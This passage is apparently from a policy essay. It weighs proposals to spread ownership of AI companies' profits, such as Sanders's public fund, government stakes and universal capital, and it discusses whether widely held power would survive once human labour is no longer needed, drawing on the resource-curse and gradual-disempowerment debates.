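Even 7 per cent is optimistic for a normal investment that also pays out 4 per cent. The $7 trillion already reflects the growth investors expect, so the fund might earn only an ordinary return even if AI companies' profits grew enormously. The faster rates require either AI companies to beat those expectations or returns on capital to rise everywhere. Trammell and Patel expect much higher returns under full automation, but they also warn that share prices could fall even as dividends rise, which would reduce payments from a fund that sets them by market value.

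The fund might also struggle to find the cash. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), cites a projection of nearly $600 billion for AI investment in the United States this year. Companies still building data centres at that pace would find it hard to also pay such dividends.

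Competition could also limit how much a fund pays out. Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 in which competition holds the combined profits of the four big AI companies to $400 billion. Half of that would give each American about $590 a year, less than the Sanders fund would pay at the start. Most of the gains would have gone to the AI companies' customers, including businesses that no longer hire translators. A fund that owned a slice of every company would therefore serve an out-of-work translator better than one that owned half of the AI industry.

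### Smaller stakes, and how far the plans have got

The Trump administration has considered much smaller stakes. According to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, officials discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily and perhaps paying the returns to households as a dividend. Anthropic was not part of those talks. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund.

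In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give up similar stakes.

If they all did, the public would own about $700 billion of shares, based on the valuation Sanders's office uses. At 4 per cent, that would pay each American $82 a year. Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a single $3 trillion company. That stake would be worth $60 billion and, at the same rate, would pay each American about $7 a year.

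AI companies have also made proposals. In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, quoted in American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, so that people "directly share in the upside" of growth from AI. Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", a form of universal basic capital. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. That motive seems plausible if the companies give away a 5 per cent stake, but it would hardly explain support for a law that takes half.

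None of these plans is close to taking effect. Republicans control the current Congress, and Sanders's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the bill did pass, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. The White House had released no details of its own plan by July. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described a government stake as an idea in circulation.

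The public seems to support spreading ownership of AI's profits much more than politicians do. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, based on the paraphrase of the question in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

If the survey used that wording, it mentioned no cost. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Many pension savers would therefore own less after the transfer, though those with small holdings might receive more in payments than they lost. Support might well drop if opponents pointed this out.

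### Who votes the shares

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Both built funds from oil money but use them differently, and neither fund resembles the one in the bill.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people receive | Public services, through the national budget | A yearly cheque, plus services that the fund helps to finance | Cheques or services, as Congress decides |
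| Usual payout | About 3 per cent of the fund a year | $1,000 to $3,284 a person from 2022 to 2025 | 5 per cent of the fund a year |
| Who controls the votes | The central bank's investment arm | A state corporation run by appointed trustees | Seven commissioners |
| Size of stakes | Normally at most 10 per cent of a company's votes | Small stakes in many companies | Half of each large AI company |

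Alaska's yearly cheque to residents was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, which makes it too unpredictable for residents to rely on. The state's $91 billion fund also helps pay for the state budget, so larger cheques leave less money for schools and roads. Norway's fund pays nothing directly to individuals, so a Norwegian who loses her job to a machine gains from it only through government services and benefits.

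Residents don't vote the shares in either place. This matters less when a fund owns a few per cent of thousands of companies, because it can't dictate to any of them. But Sanders's commission would have half the votes in every large American AI company, and would appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party. The directors they appointed would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even against the financial interests of the other shareholders.

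The bill would therefore spread ownership to 340 million people but give a seven-member commission most of the voting power. The Washington Examiner headline *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* makes this complaint. The complaint is fair, although a few founders and investors have comparable power now and don't have to disclose how they vote, whereas the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

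*An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, warns that the bill could weaken competition. American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because rivals with a shared director might stop competing. The bill would put the commission's representatives on every board. It bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but the Forum doubts anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same goals.

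On the competition view, some coordination might be good. But the companies racing to replace workers are the ones that use AI, while this fund would own the ones that supply it. Its commissioners could ask an AI developer to hold back a product, but they would have no say at an insurer or law firm that wanted to cut its staff.

A government that profits from AI may also regulate it badly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns that a government with shares would worry more about its investment than the public interest (*Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, from The Financial Express). A government with a stake in OpenAI, for example, could lose money by delaying an OpenAI model. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by making safety one of the directors' duties. But Congress would come to rely on the fund for up to $350 billion a year, and members who had promised voters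 a cheque might not want to slow the companies that paid for it.

Smaller stakes would reduce both the danger and the payments. Under a limit like Norway's, the fund could hold 10 per cent of each company, which would pay each American about $165 a year. Another option is to keep the large stake but split up the votes. Growiec and colleagues mention the economist John Roemer's 1994 proposal to give citizens coupons to invest through mutual funds. Competing funds would then hold the public's shares, so no single commission could vote all of them. Individual accounts like those Bessent favours might also split up the votes, although small shareholders often leave their votes to a fund manager.

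### Capital that moves, and countries with little of it

The owners of AI companies might respond to a higher tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, as it might in a fully automated economy, that happens within a year.

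Automation would also make factories easier to move. Today they need skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere with power and materials. Governments can now punish tax havens at fairly little economic cost because the havens' economies are small. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful to punish.

A one-time transfer of shares avoids some of this. Once the fund owns half of a company, moving to Dubai doesn't get the company those shares back. Sanders's bill also treats many companies that move abroad as American, for example if their old shareholders still own more than half of them. It makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in the new country.

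Companies would find it harder to keep attracting investment. Whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number free, so private investors would put up all the money and own half of what it built. If they paid $100 million for a data centre that raised the company's value by $150 million, their half would be worth $75 million and they would lose $25 million. The data centre would have to add more than $200 million for them to profit. Companies could borrow or reinvest profits instead, but young ones often have little profit to reinvest. Some founders would presumably start their companies in another country.

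Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by M. B. Garman that would weaken this incentive. A company's contribution to the public fund would depend on its sales in the country, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could avoid contributing only by giving up its customers there, which would be expensive in a market as large as America.

Garman's rule would also let countries with no AI companies make a claim, while most of the American plans ignore those countries. If the Sanders fund shared its $280 billion among the world's eight billion people, each would get $35 a year. As the bill stands, a call-centre worker in Manila replaced by an American AI system would get nothing.

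Such countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this faster growth to end when machines can run without workers. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for a small share of world income, and foreigners often own them. In South Africa, foreigners own about half.

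A poor country could tax or expropriate the foreign-owned machines within its borders, though it might then get no more of them. It could also buy shares in foreign AI companies without having an AI industry of its own. Norway, for example, owns part of most large American technology companies. But Norway had oil money to invest. A government that struggles to pay its teachers can't set aside much for shares, even though it would gain most by buying them before they become valuable.

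Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own the machines, inequality inside a country can look lower in the statistics, because the people who receive the profits live abroad. The country's own people would still be poorer.

### Why equal shares might not stay equal

Giving everyone the same amount of capital would not keep their wealth equal. Suppose two people each receive $100,000 in shares. One earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it. The other earns 8 per cent a year and spends half of those earnings. After 30 years, the first has $1.74 million and the second $324,000. After 60 years, the first has about $30 million and the second about $1 million.

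Trammell and Patel argue that the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, and that rising wages would no longer offset this advantage once machines replaced workers. They therefore favour a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes, even though it would discourage saving and slow growth. They would tax big inheritances especially heavily because people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they can spend, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use.

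A stake that nobody can sell limits how unequal people can become. Sanders's fund would keep its half of the AI companies no matter who bought or sold the private half, and its claim on newly issued shares would stop the companies from diluting it. If the fund paid out its whole half of the profits equally and one person ended up with the entire private half, the Gini coefficient for income from those companies would be about 0.5, compared with close to 1 without the fund. A one-time gift of shares that people could sell would set no such limit. Trammell and Patel also worry that people could lose their stake, and suggest that governments might have to cap how fast people can spend the assets they and their children will live on.

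Returns differ partly because some investors can buy assets that others can't. Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025 that an American saving through a retirement account couldn't invest directly in xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. One reason is that much of a technology company's value lies in secrets, which small investors can't easily assess. Trammell and Patel add that as wealth becomes concentrated, companies may stop listing their shares because ordinary people's savings will be too small to matter.

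In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both prepared for stock market listings that NOTUS described as likely to be among the largest in history, and Anthropic listed in November. This counts against that last prediction, at least for now, because companies that need so much money still want access to the whole market. Once a company lists, anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, and index funds can buy them for savers who don't choose shares themselves.

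But a company usually lists on the stock market after its fastest growth, so the gains from that growth go mainly to its founders, early employees and private investors. (Savers can own a little of a private company by buying shares in a listed company that has invested in it, as Microsoft has in OpenAI.) If a company were worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, it would have to reach $15 trillion before the new shareholders made ten times their money. That is more than Sanders's office thought all the companies covered by the bill were worth together in June.

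Listings like Anthropic's therefore weaken the claim that ordinary savers can't invest in AI, but do little to weaken the claim that they invest late. Savers who buy shares also take a real risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that American share prices were historically high in August and could fall if a speculative bubble bursts. People without savings can't buy shares, and 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022.

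## Whether widely spread power would last once labour is not needed

Plans to spread ownership rely on laws, and a law lasts only while people with power have a reason to keep it. For the past two centuries, rulers and employers have had a strong reason to treat ordinary people reasonably well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025.

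Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a girl's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. With taxes at 30 per cent, it collects $15,000 more from her, so the spending makes financial sense even if the government doesn't care about children. If a machine can do any job she trains for, schooling no longer raises her pay and the government never recovers its $10,000.

Kulveit and colleagues trace much of modern politics to states' dependence on their citizens. States needed workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, so they paid for schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education as autocracies and became democracies about two generations later.

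Weapons had similar effects in the ancient world, according to research that Drago and Laine cite in *The Intelligence Curse*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they held power. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population. When armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, economic inequality fell.

### What happened in the oil states

Drago and Laine compare a state that gets its revenue from AI to one that gets it from oil. Countries rich in natural resources have tended to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. One explanation is that a government with oil can pay its army and its supporters without taxing anyone. It needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port, and gains little by educating the rest of the population.

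The figures that Drago and Laine collect show how much resource-rich countries differ:

| Country | Income from natural resources | How people have fared |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30 per cent of state revenue | Among the richest and happiest people in the world |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | About a third of state revenue | 73.5 per cent lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Oman | Just over $8,000 a person per year | Child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010 |
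| Equatorial Guinea | Just over $8,000 a person per year | Infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same period |

Norway and Congo get a similar share of their revenue from resources, though Norway gets far more money per person. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions saved Norway. Congo has had decades of war, which could explain much of its poverty.

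Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine rely on, argue that such rulers mainly want to stay in power. They argue that these rulers keep the money for a small circle unless they face a credible threat of revolt, as in Oman, in which case they buy people off with public services.

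Democracies seem to cope better with resource wealth. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) treat Norway as the leading example of a country that combined resource wealth with high growth and low inequality. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil.

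Norway doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people, because about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, police and army. Even Equatorial Guinea's ruler needs guards who will obey him. AI could replace the guards as well as the taxpayers. The prospect of declining oil production has also given countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills. AI won't run out, so states that rely on it would lack that reason.

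(Economists also use "resource curse" for the claim that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this. The finding leaves the argument about rulers' incentives untouched.)

The oil states therefore only partly support the analogy. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes has less reason to look after them, but strong institutions or fear of revolt can outweigh that. Oman's example would be hard to repeat if AI could spot a revolt before it began. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, draws the same analogy and concludes that AI should be available to everyone. Wide access would restore the government's incentive only if people could use AI to earn incomes worth taxing,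 which the translator with a free model found hard to do.

### When the rich need nobody

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies similar reasoning to economic elites. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the fear of machines escaping human control has drawn attention away from a more pressing problem, "Humans vs Humans". Carvalho argues that elites would lose their reason to support redistribution even if AI were cheap and no company dominated it. Other parts of the argument seem close to the control view, and the paper also describes how a few AI companies might absorb much of the world economy.

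In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. The village with ten owners shows how AI could change that decision. Sharing 41 per cent of the profits costs the ten owners a total of $495 a day, after they get back their own portions. If they refused and unrest stopped production half the time, they would lose an average of $675 of their $1,350 daily profit, so sharing would be cheaper. If surveillance and robot guards cut the stoppages to one day in ten, refusing would cost an average of $135 a day, which is $360 less than sharing.

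Surveillance already seems to work this way to some extent. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases help suppress it.

Carvalho also expects the rich to become harder to tax. A medieval lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and had obligations to them in return. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays staff and buys what it wants, and the state taxes each of these transactions. If the factory made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, the family would sell and buy very little, leaving the state little to tax.

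This argument combines the control view with the technology view. People do the harm by refusing to share, but they can refuse because machines have replaced the people they used to depend on. If Carvalho is right, comparing the same AI under different owners shows how much ownership matters at that moment, but not whether a fairer pattern of ownership would last, because the technology also affects who can take control.

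The argument is weaker where no separate elite exists. In the village where everyone owns an equal share, no small group is paying for everyone else, so nobody has that motive for ending the arrangement. Greed is still a motive, because ten people who controlled the robot guards could raise their own incomes from $15 to $136.50 a day by seizing the rest of the shares. Carvalho calls the worst outcome a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be disastrous, and suggests that ordinary people might find allies if elites quarrel with each other.

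### Losing influence when nobody seizes power

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies and states serve people tolerably well because people vote, spend money and do the work.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper at that work. A firm that waits for a person to approve each investment falls behind one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals.
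3. Firms and families see this coming and spend less on training people, which makes people less useful still.
4. People lose the leverage that their work gave them, and as their wages shrink they lose influence as customers too.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws help them to replace more people.
6. Eventually people can no longer change the direction of the economy or the state. They may be comfortable for a long time, but later they might have to compete with machines for land and energy.

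Spreading ownership would not stop this by itself, since each small owner faces the same choice as a large one. Suppose all 100 villagers own equal shares. Fifty insist on approving what their AI managers do and earn 7 per cent a year, while the other fifty let the AI decide and earn 10 per cent. If everyone reinvests their earnings, the cautious half will own 30 per cent of the village's capital after 30 years and 16 per cent after 60. By then AI will be running most of the economy without supervision, although no villager intended that.

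Government redistribution has a different drawback. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the payments solve an economic problem by making people rely more on the government's goodwill when the government has less reason to show it.

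Duvenaud fears that politics would then become a contest in which each group could gain only at another's expense. He also expects governments to restrict protest, because a country could hardly function if 30 or 40 per cent of its people had nothing else to do. That forecast is rather speculative, since many pensioners already live on state payments and mostly defend their incomes by voting.

### Davidson's reply

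Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if machines do all the work and can't own anything, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from newly built systems could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

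Competition might force an owner to let AI run a business unsupervised, but the owner could still keep the profits. In the village, the fifty people who stopped supervising their managers still own 84 per cent of the capital after 60 years.

Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a small number of people. Presidents and the heads of AI companies seem unlikely to lose control too if their AI systems do what they want. There are few enough of them to reach agreements, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Davidson guesses that well-behaved AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

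Kulveit answered that Davidson was relying on people owning index funds and on states taxing AI, and that both are harder than they sound. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, but when the economy is changing quickly, the list may miss the companies that matter most. Kulveit cited Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which disputes that humanity could stay in charge by living off its capital while AI did the work. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

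Suppose a woman owns 1 per cent of every company in the world, and the companies are together worth $100 trillion. Over 20 years they double in value. Meanwhile new companies grow to be worth $800 trillion, mostly before she can buy their shares. She is twice as rich, but she now owns only 0.2 per cent of the total.

This is a good reason not to rely on index funds to keep power widely spread. But it does little to refute Davidson, because the founders of the new companies are people too. The aristocrats also lost out to other people, so their story fits Davidson's forecast of concentration at least as well as Kulveit's.

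The point about taxes is stronger. Taxes and property rights both depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson asked why people would rely on the state any more than they do now, since it already protects everything they own. Another participant replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on a pension may starve if she loses it.

Kulveit also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what to tax or how to spend it. People might own AI companies in the same way, holding shares but having little influence over what the companies do. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is weak evidence that owners could lose control without noticing. Duvenaud accepts that people might keep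 a small share of the machines' output forever, and a small share of an enormous economy could still provide a good living.

### The premises that decide it

Davidson and Kulveit disagree most about whom an AI system would serve. Davidson assumes people can have AI that pursues their interests and tells them the truth. Kulveit thinks the danger would remain even if AI did what its developers wanted. An AI that works faithfully for a ministry or a company serves the institution, whose interests may differ from those of everyone in it, including the person at the top. Davidson replies that the person at the top would foresee this and change the AI's instructions.

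Davidson's conclusion also depends on the law continuing to treat AI systems as property, on shareholders and office-holders keeping real control, and on a few governments and companies being able to limit their rivalry. If all these conditions held, some people would stay in charge, but probably not most, and if any of them failed badly, even the powerful could lose their influence.

Neither side expects power to stay widely spread by default, and for someone judging plans to spread power, that matters more than their disagreement. Davidson accepts that states would lose much of their incentive to serve citizens whose work they didn't need, and finds it fairly convincing that most people could lose power through markets without anyone seizing it.

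### What could make it last

A constitutional right to a share of capital income would be harder to repeal than a yearly payment. Paying everyone the same amount would also reduce the fighting that Duvenaud expects, because no group could vote itself a larger share. But a government could leave the right in place and let its value shrink. For example, a constitution might promise people 40 per cent of all capital income. If owners then moved half of their production into households like the one Carvalho describes, where robots make everything and nobody reports any income, payments would fall by half without any change in the law. One early sign would be machines using much more electricity each year while their owners' reported income hardly grew. Another would be new conditions on who could receive the payments.

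People would also need voting control over the companies and funds they owned, or they would be in the king's position. They might give up that control voluntarily, because making decisions is tedious and AI may do it better. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes, how much it spends unsupervised, and how complicated laws become. Another useful measure would be how often shareholders or voters overturn recommendations from managers and their AI systems. If they almost never did, their control might be only nominal.

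Carvalho suggests choosing some members of the legislature by lottery, as ancient Athens did for its councils. The rich couldn't decide who got the seats, but inexperienced members might lean heavily on AI advisers. Votes of any kind matter only if the police and army respect the result. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot might obey whoever controlled it. So a sharp fall in the number of people needed to carry out an order to use force would be one of the most serious warning signs.

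Limits on concentration would have to cover control as well as ownership. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51 per cent of a $100 billion company. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies with a combined value of $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30 per cent of their profits. A rule that covered only the investor's direct holdings would leave out two-thirds of that value. Carvalho wants competition authorities to trace such chains and to return to the original aim of American antitrust law. Senator John Sherman, the main author of the Sherman Act of 1890, compared control over the necessities of life to the power of a king.

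Competition between countries could cause such limits to fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect most restrictions on AI to be temporary, since the more a restriction costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. Trammell and Patel think the progressive tax they favour would have to be global to prevent extreme inequality. A likely early sign of failure is a government exempting its AI companies from rules that bind everyone else, on the grounds that it must keep up with a rival. Carvalho thinks this has already begun in the United States.

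All of these protections would be easier to win while employers and governments still need people, but many people may not ask for them in time. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce over the next 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own job. Davidson argues for waiting, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and AI could help to solve it. That is reasonable advice for people who will still have power later, but poor advice for workers, because they stand to lose their ability to respond.

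Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. If that figure rose towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would need their citizens' earnings much less. The contrast between Norway and Congo shows that the source of a government's revenue is a poor guide on its own to how it treats people, so it would also be worth checking whether the government was cutting spending on schools and whether strikes still won concessions.

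Acting early could matter even if nobody tried to take power. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument by Laine that AI could freeze the distribution of wealth. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and each person's share of total wealth would stay fixed once human work stopped mattering. Laine fears permanent inequality, but the same reasoning implies that equal shares would stay equal if people received them beforehand. For the reasons Trammell and Patel give, those shares would probably become unequal anyway, so preserving even a fair start would require limits on concentration.
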